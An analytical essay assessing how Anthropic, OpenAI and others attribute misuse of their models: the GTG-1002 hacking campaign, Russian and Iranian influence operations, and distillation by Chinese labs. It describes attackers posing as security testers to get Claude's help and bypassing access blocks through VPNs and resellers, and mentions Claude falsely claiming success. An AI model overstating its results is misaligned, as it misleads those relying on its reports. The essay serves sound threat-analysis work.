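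Other claims are harder to grade. Russia-based developers of a drone swarm said they had received money from Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. They were working with real drone hardware, so the claim is possible, but freelancers also have reasons to exaggerate their connections, so F3 seems about right. One extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies they had also robbed. This claim is also F3, but the reward platform, HackerOne, could raise it to F1 by checking its payment records.

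An instruction such as "Scan this network" can't be true or false, so it needs different treatment. A target that an operator enters is good evidence of what they want to attack. The code can also grade Claude's statements. Based on its record in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude would get a D for its claims of success, but the raw output of a command it ran deserves more trust.

### Marking the report

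The table rates the two November 2025 documents on five points. The first four come directly from the directive, and the fifth is related to its standard on explaining changed judgements.

| Test | What Anthropic published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sources described | Cites request volumes and activity patterns as evidence of automation, but no sources for the link to China | Partly met |
| Uncertainty stated | Admits that it sees only Claude and that Claude made false claims; gives "high confidence" in the post without reasons, and no level in the full report | Partly met |
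| Evidence split from judgement | Presents state sponsorship as a fact and the pace of requests as proof of autonomy | Mostly not met |
| Alternatives weighed | Considers no other sponsor and no other motive | Not met |
| Errors corrected | Corrected the request rate within a day and dated the change | Met |

The report's most serious fault is that it doesn't consider other explanations of who ran the campaign. A contractor might have run it for the Chinese state, or a private group might have hoped to sell the state the results. A criminal gang is less likely, because Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and Anthropic has unspecified evidence that the group handed its access to other teams, although criminals also sell access to one another. Anthropic describes the operation as well resourced and on a scale typical of states, but scale is weak evidence of a state sponsor if,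 as Anthropic also warns, less experienced and less resourced groups might now be able to mount such attacks.

### Critics and replies

Security researchers soon complained about the missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that the report had no indicators and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf methods it described. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he suggested that Anthropic had left out indicators to avoid a challenge to its claims. Fingerprints of common tools would have helped very little, but the attackers also tested their code by making victims' systems contact a server. If the report had listed the addresses of any such servers, other organisations could have searched for them.

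An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and their ATT&CK techniques, and found none of it in the GTG-1002 report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with a report from the month before by the security firm Volexity, on a group believed to have links to China. Volexity published indicators and explained why it was highly confident that the group used language models. It had no single piece of evidence that could prove this, but the group made nonsensical decisions, worked at an unusual pace and ran a wide variety of campaigns. Anthropic could have explained its attribution in a similar way without releasing any logs.

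Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. The report gives general answers to some of these questions, but it includes no prompts, code samples or failure counts that would let a reader work out more.

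Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have policy interests in the case. Graham referred to the campaign when he told the House Committee on Homeland Security why the United States should keep its lead over China in computing power. These interests don't make the attribution wrong. But the directive rightly requires independence from policy preferences, and a company that wants a particular policy has more need to show its evidence.

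Some of the doubts now look weaker. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that researchers had found AI agents unable to carry out multi-step tasks without human input. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a theft in which AI agents did nearly all the work, taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours.

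Others wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought hackers who wanted to stay hidden would build their own system, so perhaps these hackers wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was useful. Anthropic has since described a Chinese municipal police unit and a local state security bureau using it for routine surveillance work. Microsoft had linked two Chinese groups to OpenAI's models in 2024, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

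Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence that the report left out. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched what Anthropic thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not share.

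The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the best of this evidence, but Klein didn't name the earlier groups or say how close the match was. Spies from many countries are interested in technology companies and government agencies. Office hours suggest salaried staff, who could work for a private contractor, and several other countries share China's time zone. China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, but a government would say this whether or not it had sponsored the attack. Klein's evidence makes Chinese sponsorship likely, but high confidence would require the details he withheld.

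### How much evidence to publish

Klein responded to the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. Private sharing helps those partners protect themselves, but organisations without such agreements do not receive the indicators, and independent researchers still cannot test the attribution.

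A lab has good reasons to keep some evidence private, although Klein didn't give these reasons to CyberScoop. If a lab describes exactly what exposed one group, the next group can avoid it. Logs may contain stolen data or victims' names, and if the lab is wrong about a user, it could publish an innocent person's conversations. ODNI tells analysts to include personal information only when a specific analytic purpose requires it, and labs could adopt the same rule. Anthropic did something similar in September 2026, when it withheld the names of scientists and institutions from its biological cases. Naming the scientists could have put them at risk, and Anthropic wasn't claiming that they meant harm.

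These reasons justify withholding prompts and detection rules, but they don't justify an attribution with no explanation. Klein described several kinds of evidence to a reporter without naming a victim or revealing how Anthropic's filters work, so the report could have included them too. A lab could also publish the dates of the activity, its confidence level, and the alternatives it rejected, with reasons. It could let an outside reviewer with no stake in the result read the remaining evidence in confidence. US agencies must review samples of their own analysis against the directive, and their analysts can take complaints about bias to an ombuds. These checks are internal, but a lab whose reports also support its policy arguments probably needs an external check.

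### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report is better in several ways. It publishes indicators for many of its cases, including domains, a network address and app identifiers for a network of fake dating apps. It also assigns different confidence levels to different claims. In one Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor for government clients. It had low confidence that a contractor, rather than a state agency acting directly, was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The report includes one reason to suspect a contractor, which is that the operator had also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government offices.

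The standards still vary from case to case. Anthropic doesn't define its confidence levels, and it gives none for some attributions, including GTG-20006's. It warns about relying on sophistication as a clue, but it credits a Chinese intelligence writer with "state-grade tradecraft" partly because the work was sophisticated.

Anthropic later calls the GTG-1002 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds weaker than "high confidence". It may have become less sure, or it may have chosen a looser phrase. The directive's seventh standard would have required Anthropic to explain the difference.

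Only Anthropic can say how likely it thinks Chinese sponsorship is, since it has the evidence that Klein withheld. If it meant "very likely", it could have stated its confidence separately and written the attribution like this: "GTG-1002 very likely worked for the Chinese state, directly or as a contractor. We think so because its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, although a private group hoping to sell to the state could have left similar traces."

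## Identifying influence operations from what their operators type

Researchers who study propaganda usually start with published posts and work back to whoever wrote them. An AI lab can sometimes read the operators' own account of what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT to draft internal progress reports. Operators in Russia aimed the first, Dark Clark, at Latin America. The second, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran.

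### Dark Clark

Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content. Much of the activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

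The reports described a research platform called the Social Research Center, which the operators appear to have controlled through a fake persona named Mia Clark. They used Clark's name to hire, pay and direct researchers (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research, and concluded that the researchers didn't know they were working for Russians. An outside investigator could therefore have interviewed the centre's staff and still missed the connection.

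The operators also claimed responsibility for a hoax in Peru. In May 2026, schools in Lima received emails that seemed to come from the regional education authority. The emails told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, published by the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews, adds that the hoax came to light only two months later, after Ukraine's embassy enquired and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

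### Language, location and matching posts

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Dark Clark's operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. The Bogus Bylines operators mostly wrote in Persian and appeared to be in Iran. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real location, so their internet addresses alone would have been poor evidence of where they were. Their languages don't prove it either, because millions of people speak Russian or Persian abroad.

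Language is still a more useful clue for a lab than for an outside analyst, who has often had to look for foreign-sounding mistakes in published text. ChatGPT can remove those mistakes. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, said AI helped the Iranian operators write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators' original language remains in their prompts, which only the lab can see.

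A lab can also search the internet for text that its model produced. In a Chinese case from 2025, OpenAI's investigators connected posts on X with long articles on Latin American news sites because the same operation had used ChatGPT for both. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that the team could not have made the connection otherwise. If the model produced an article before it appeared online, the user probably helped publish it, but a user who pastes in an article that is already public may only want a translation.

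Matching posts are also the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. OpenAI found almost 100 Bogus Bylines articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in roughly a dozen outlets under seven invented names. It didn't identify the outlets, but anyone can search for the invented names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) lists a small Florida newspaper, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor among those that ran pieces by the nonexistent freelance writer "Ervin B. Hoskins". According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), another of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Meta has different data from OpenAI, so its finding gives some separate support for the link to Iran. Neither company's finding shows who in Iran wanted the articles.

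### Reports written for a boss

Internal reports are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". BlackSeaNews reports that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own work.

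The Peruvian claim has more support than most, but the press coverage shows only that the stories appeared, and the ministry's warning that somebody sent the emails. An operator looking for incidents to claim could have learned about both from the news. Evidence that the operator knew something before it was public would be much stronger. For example, an operator who told ChatGPT before the ministry's warning that the emails were forged was probably involved or knew someone who was. Early drafts of the emails would also help, as would the photographs that some schools supposedly sent back, if nobody had published them. OpenAI can make these comparisons because its logs record when each prompt arrived, but outsiders can't unless OpenAI publishes the dates.

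The reports are more reliable about the organisation than about its achievements. An operator who invents a success still has to report it to someone, and it has to concern a subject that person cares about. Dark Clark's reports are therefore good evidence that the operation had a chain of command and an interest in discrediting Ukraine, even if many of the successes they claim are false.

### Operators who name their employers

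The operators in GTG-34001 used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic removed three accounts and linked each to a different Iranian institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is part of the culture ministry; a provincial propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, which is part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

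They probably did so because Claude writes a better ministry plan if it knows which ministry the plan is for. The GTG-1002 hackers also described their jobs to Claude, but they claimed to be security testers, which made their requests look acceptable. Saying you work for Iranian state propaganda makes your requests look less acceptable, so the claim is easier to believe. Someone trying to frame Iran could have made the same claims, but they would also have had to produce a great deal of administrative paperwork, including organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

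Anthropic corroborated the operators' statements with institutional branding in document footers and public information about the people involved. For a director-level official at the Bina observatory, it also used technical data from the account. The footers are the weakest evidence, because anyone can ask Claude to put an institution's name on a document. The Bina operator also wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson, and the network attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND. Public information can confirm that an official exists, but not that the official was using the account. The technical data might show who was, but Anthropic doesn't say what it found.

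Anthropic says the operators worked "within or on behalf of" the institutions, which could include contractors as well as employees. Outsiders can look up the institutions and some of the channels that carried the content, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the conversations, which are the main evidence for the attribution.

### The possible link to Politology

Dark Clark may be connected to Politology, an influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. In February 2026, the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that Russia's SVR intelligence service had taken over the network. They identified more than 60 Russian operatives.

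Anthropic had named Politology a month before OpenAI's report, in the case it calls GTG-04001. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. The scripts praised the country's government and Wagner, and attacked France. Anthropic judged that this person was Politology's local media coordinator and called the operation "Russian state-directed", without giving a confidence level.

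Some of the best evidence that this was an organised operation is its office paperwork. The operator had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also helped score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. A lone supporter of Russia would have little use for such documents. But the paperwork doesn't show that the employer was Politology, since other Russian organisations might make the same demands.

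The investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the group's activities. As with Microsoft's leads in 2024, the tip may have made unremarkable material, here ordinary pro-Russian writing, look like confirmation. Anthropic also says the researchers' work confirmed the identities of the people involved, so the two are not fully independent sources. But the researchers had other evidence that didn't depend on interpreting anyone's writing and that a lab could check against its own payment records. In July they reported finding invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic.

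OpenAI was more cautious about Dark Clark, which it did not attribute to a specific actor, though it said that some evidence suggested connections to Politology. According to Lautman, the operators had claimed credit for a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Others had already linked both to Politology. The operators had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

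This caution was justified. People who claim other people's work might easily have claimed Politology's, so the dog collars and graffiti are weak evidence that the operators belonged to Politology. Their questions could have come from employees checking what the press knew about their network, or from a rival team looking for ideas. Some of the coverage left out this caution. In November, BlackSeaNews, relying on other news sites, wrote that the researchers had attributed the campaign to Politology.

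A record of threat actors shared between the labs might have helped settle the question. Anthropic could have entered the Bangui operator's payment details, phone numbers and reusable instructions, and OpenAI could have searched for them in Dark Clark's accounts. A match would be much stronger evidence than a boast about dog collars. OpenAI could also compare Dark Clark's accounts with the ChatGPT subscriptions on the invoices, since All Eyes on Wagner did not establish a connection between them. Finding no match would mean little, because a network with dozens of operatives on two continents might use many cards and phone numbers. The record would also have to include the source of each clue. Otherwise, a single tip from All Eyes on Wagner could appear in two labs' entries and look like two pieces of evidence.

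### "Originating in", "aligned with" and "associated with"

OpenAI's other 2026 reports use phrases that are easy to confuse. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters as "likely originating from China", which refers to the users' location. Elsewhere that month, OpenAI judged that some accounts were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. One user had described their social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism or trolling. But OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to, and a volunteer or a marketing firm can also serve a party's interests.

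"Associated with" is stronger. OpenAI called a person it had described in February "associated with Chinese law enforcement". The phrase indicates a relationship with an institution, but not that the institution ordered the work.

In August, OpenAI said that the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert institute, "very likely originated in Russia". Real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the Russian operators, so it left open who ran the institute.

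### A firm with unknown customers

With commercial propaganda, as with the Changsha students, a lab may know the operator but not the customer. In GTG-54002, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them.

There is good evidence that the sites belong together. Their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and they all ran on shared infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, several published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic published a sample of the domains and an identifier for the shared system, so outsiders can check the connections between the sites. Anthropic says much less about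 how it connected them to LKM.

The prompts were also less revealing than Dark Clark's reports. They specified a technical format, a maximum length and the number of links for each article, and a program can generate articles in bulk without naming a client in its prompts. Anthropic says the network changed its politics to suit paying customers, but it could not confirm who any of them were. It seems to have inferred that they existed from the firm's business and its willingness to rewrite the same story for opposing sides. LKM may partly have been trying to attract visitors for its own benefit, since the articles were also designed to improve the sites' search rankings.

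The network's links to Congo are the best clue to a customer's identity. It published 318 articles about the country, usually supporting the Congolese government, and in its first weeks most of the fake personas following its X accounts had links to Congo. But those articles were less than 4 per cent of the total. Anthropic suggested that one or more customers might have a stake in the conflict, and it found no evidence that any government directed the work. A mining investor, for example, might also want coverage that supports the Congolese government.

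OpenAI knew even less about who ran Bogus Bylines. It said the activity looked consistent with a commercial actor running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the actor or a client. The Iranian government is an obvious candidate for the client because the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, but that alone isn't enough to show that it paid for them.

### Measuring spread

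OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based on how far an operation's content spreads beyond where its operators posted it.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Ratings by the labs |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | None of the cases above |
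| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the operators' own accounts | GTG-54002; Bogus Bylines' social media comments |
| Three | Several platforms, with pickup by real users | GTG-34001; International Burke Institute |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream news | GTG-04001; Bogus Bylines' articles |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
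| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the cases above |

An operation's rating doesn't depend on how much it publishes. Anthropic put GTG-54002 in Category Two despite its thousands of articles, because it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Dark Clark's Peruvian hoax used only some forged emails, but it reached newspapers on two continents and drew a response from a European politician, which fits Category Five. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted.

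The scale doesn't fit the kind of deception Dark Clark used in Ecuador well. Some schools there obeyed forged instructions to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater, and the country's education minister condemned the ceremonies. The operation might even seem to qualify for Category Six, but the schools were obeying what they thought were official orders, not responding to a story that had spread.

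The labs also set different thresholds for the same category. In August, OpenAI described Category Three as requiring some signs that content had reached authentic audiences. Anthropic assigned Category Three to GTG-54006, an operation that made fake news videos in Bangladesh, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels carrying them. Under OpenAI's description, that operation would be in Category Two.

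Category Four has a similar problem, because it doesn't distinguish between fooling a news outlet and controlling one. Radio Lengo Songo gave GTG-04001 a real audience, but All Eyes on Wagner found that Wagner had created and funded the station, so getting the scripts on air there hardly counts as a breakout. Local news outlets also carried the content, which better supports the rating. Some of the Bogus Bylines articles may also have been published without fooling an editor, since Daily Kos says its staff don't review community posts before publication.

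The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. One outlet that published Bogus Bylines articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may never have seen the articles. A false story can also spread because people are angry about it or trying to correct it. Some of Dark Clark's claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. These responses are evidence of reach, but they may also have limited the damage. To find out whether the Peruvian hoax turned Poles against Ukraine, researchers would need to compare the opinions of people who saw the story with those of similar people who didn't.

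## Attributing distillation campaigns to named companies

Distillation means training an AI model on answers from a stronger model. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company covertly collects a model's answers on an industrial scale, without permission, to reproduce its abilities in another model. A single request is rarely enough to identify illicit distillation. Anyone might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but tens of thousands of variations of that request from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious.

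### Seven named companies

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, for what it calls national security reasons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese labs of getting around this restriction to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused the same three again, along with four others. It claimed high confidence both times. The exchange counts in the table are minimums.

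| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | None given |
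| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | None given | None given |
| SenseTime | Not named | None given | None given | None given |

The totals don't reliably show which company did the most distillation, because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain why it counted only two weeks of DeepSeek's traffic, and those weeks may have been unusually busy. It gave no dates for the February campaigns.

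The figures for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US senators dated 10 June, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, through some 25,000 accounts. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the next eight weeks to reach the September total. This is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June, but it hasn't said so.

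### The evidence for each name

In February, Anthropic said it had used internet addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request other than its text), traces of infrastructure, and in some cases observations by industry partners. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated rhythm, which is good evidence that they belonged together but doesn't show whose they were. Anthropic says it linked them to DeepSeek by tracing request metadata to specific researchers there. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

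Anthropic also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Both observations are weak evidence that MiniMax ran the campaign, because many labs release models at similar times and any developer might want to try the newest Claude.

The metadata matters most, but Anthropic doesn't say what it was. An employee's work email address would be much more persuasive than a common surname. Anthropic could have said what type of information matched without naming the researchers.

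The September report describes what the companies did with Claude in far more detail than how Anthropic identified them, and it includes no indicators for the distillation cases. Some of the undisclosed evidence may be strong. For example, Anthropic reports that Zhipu employees switched models because they thought other models had weaker safeguards, so Anthropic had presumably read the employees' own explanations.

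Other inferences are less convincing. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax, but it doesn't name the shell company or describe the evidence connecting them. Anthropic suspects the reseller was meant to collect training data, partly because it offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But an ordinary reseller in China might offer the same selection, since its customers can buy Chinese models directly.

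Google Threat Intelligence Group named nobody when it described similar activity in February. It attributed the activity to private companies and researchers around the world, and gave one example, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It inferred this purpose from the breadth of the questions. By not giving names, Google avoids accusing the wrong company, but customers and regulators can't act on the report.

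The US government named companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued two days before Anthropic's September report. The agencies accused five of the seven companies that Anthropic accused, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and added a lab called StepFun. They thought the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

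The advisory offers limited corroboration, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and some of the agencies' evidence may be Anthropic's. The advisory also contains mistakes or loose wording. It dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

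### Resellers and relayed requests

Chinese labs generally reach Claude through proxy resellers, also called "transfer stations". One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some resellers also use stolen access keys.

Accounts are a poor unit for attribution because one account can carry requests from several companies. After Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic, Alibaba moved to a second. Some of the accounts, apparently in this second pool, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who attributed all the traffic from those accounts to Alibaba would wrongly include its competitors' requests.

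Attributing requests individually is safer than attributing all of a reseller's traffic to one company. Anthropic found that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, which could help separate its traffic from that of the reseller's other customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the 151 million exchanges this way.

Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who reached it through coding tools. This also complicates attribution, because the person typing, the company relaying the request and the holder of the Claude account were all different, and a reseller often stood between the last two.

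One user whose requests DeepSeek relayed to Claude was an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. The requests contained working login details for a Russian government database. An analyst who relied on their content might report that a Russian defence agency was using Claude, when the worker had chosen DeepSeek. The Iranian propagandists in GTG-34001 revealed who they were by telling Claude where they worked. In a relayed request, the same kind of statement could be true and still lead an analyst to attribute the request to the wrong party.

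Working hours are also less useful for attribution. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude. The requests would have reached Anthropic on Xiaomi's schedule, perhaps long after the customers had finished. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, so it could have trained on Claude's answers without sending the requests that produced them.

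### Weighing a shared trace

An analyst can compare two traces by estimating each one's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the trace would be if the suspected company were responsible than if someone else were. Multiplying the odds that the company is responsible by this ratio gives the new odds after the trace is found. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Company A sent a batch of requests. The requests contain the name of a private test server that only Company A's staff use. The analyst estimates a 60 per cent chance of finding that name if Company A sent them, and a 1 per cent chance if anyone else did, since a former employee might have reused some code. The likelihood ratio is 60, so the odds that Company A was responsible rise to 60 to 4, or 15 to 1, which is a probability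 of about 94 per cent.

Now suppose the analyst instead finds a proxy address that Company A and four other labs have used before. The chance of seeing it might be 60 per cent if Company A sent the requests and 40 per cent if someone else did. The ratio is only 1.5, so the probability that Company A sent them rises from 20 to about 27 per cent.

If ten such addresses all belong to one reseller, the last nine add very little evidence to the first, because anyone who buys from that reseller will probably use several of them. An analyst could easily overlook this and multiply by 1.5 ten times. That would seriously overstate the evidence, giving a ratio of about 58 and a probability of about 94 per cent, almost the same as for the private server.

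The result for the private server also depends on the estimated 1 per cent chance of finding its name in someone else's requests. If the name had appeared in code published online, that chance might be 10 per cent, which would reduce the ratio to 6 and the probability to 60 per cent.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the internet address evidence it found pointed to DeepSeek's offices, which would be a strong clue, or to a reseller, which would be a weak one. The metadata matching Moonshot's senior staff is probably fairly strong evidence, unless a reseller or contractor had filled in those employees' details.

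### Four explanations of Alibaba's traffic

Even if Alibaba's employees sent the requests, the company may not have approved them. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on their first explanation and then looking for support. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, then considers which evidence the choice depends on and what new information could change it.

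The table applies this method to Alibaba's campaign, taking Anthropic's descriptions as accurate.

| Evidence | Company policy | A team acting alone | A data vendor | The reseller's other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The traffic moved to new accounts after a ban | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Each request contained the same instruction | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
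| The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Claude's answers helped to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Claude also helped to build Alibaba's internal systems for developing models | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Doesn't fit |

The shared accounts and the quick move after the ban don't help with attribution, because a reseller would probably provide new accounts to any good customer. The reseller's other customers are the least likely explanation. Anthropic may have wrongly assigned some of their traffic to Alibaba, but unrelated customers are unlikely to all send the same instruction or work on Alibaba's internal systems.

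A data vendor is more plausible. Vendors sold transcripts to SenseTime, and one could have collected Claude's answers for Alibaba. A vendor would have had less reason to help build Alibaba's internal systems, unless it was also a contractor. Alibaba could also have bought some answers and collected others itself.

The scale of the campaign is the main reason to doubt that a team acted alone. If each exchange cost one cent, a price assumed here for illustration, the busiest days would have cost about $30,000 each. A team might hide a bill that large for a week, but probably not for three months. However, stolen cards and resellers' discounts could have made the bill much smaller, and a large company's research teams may have generous budgets.

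Company policy is therefore the best explanation, if "policy" includes managers who knew and didn't object. This conclusion relies heavily on the claim about Qwen, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows what Alibaba trained Qwen on. Claude's logs might show employees preparing the data, but the training would have happened on Alibaba's computers. Purchase approvals or instructions from managers would be better evidence, and Alibaba is most likely to have them. Until someone produces them, Anthropic's phrase "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which it uses once, is easier to defend than "Alibaba".

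### Responses and criticism

The companies have said little. Alibaba had not replied to China's state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours (*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林, 2026). Silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers might advise it whether or not the accusation is true.

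The Chinese government has said more. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that in July the government insisted that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently. In September China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusations baseless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise AI.

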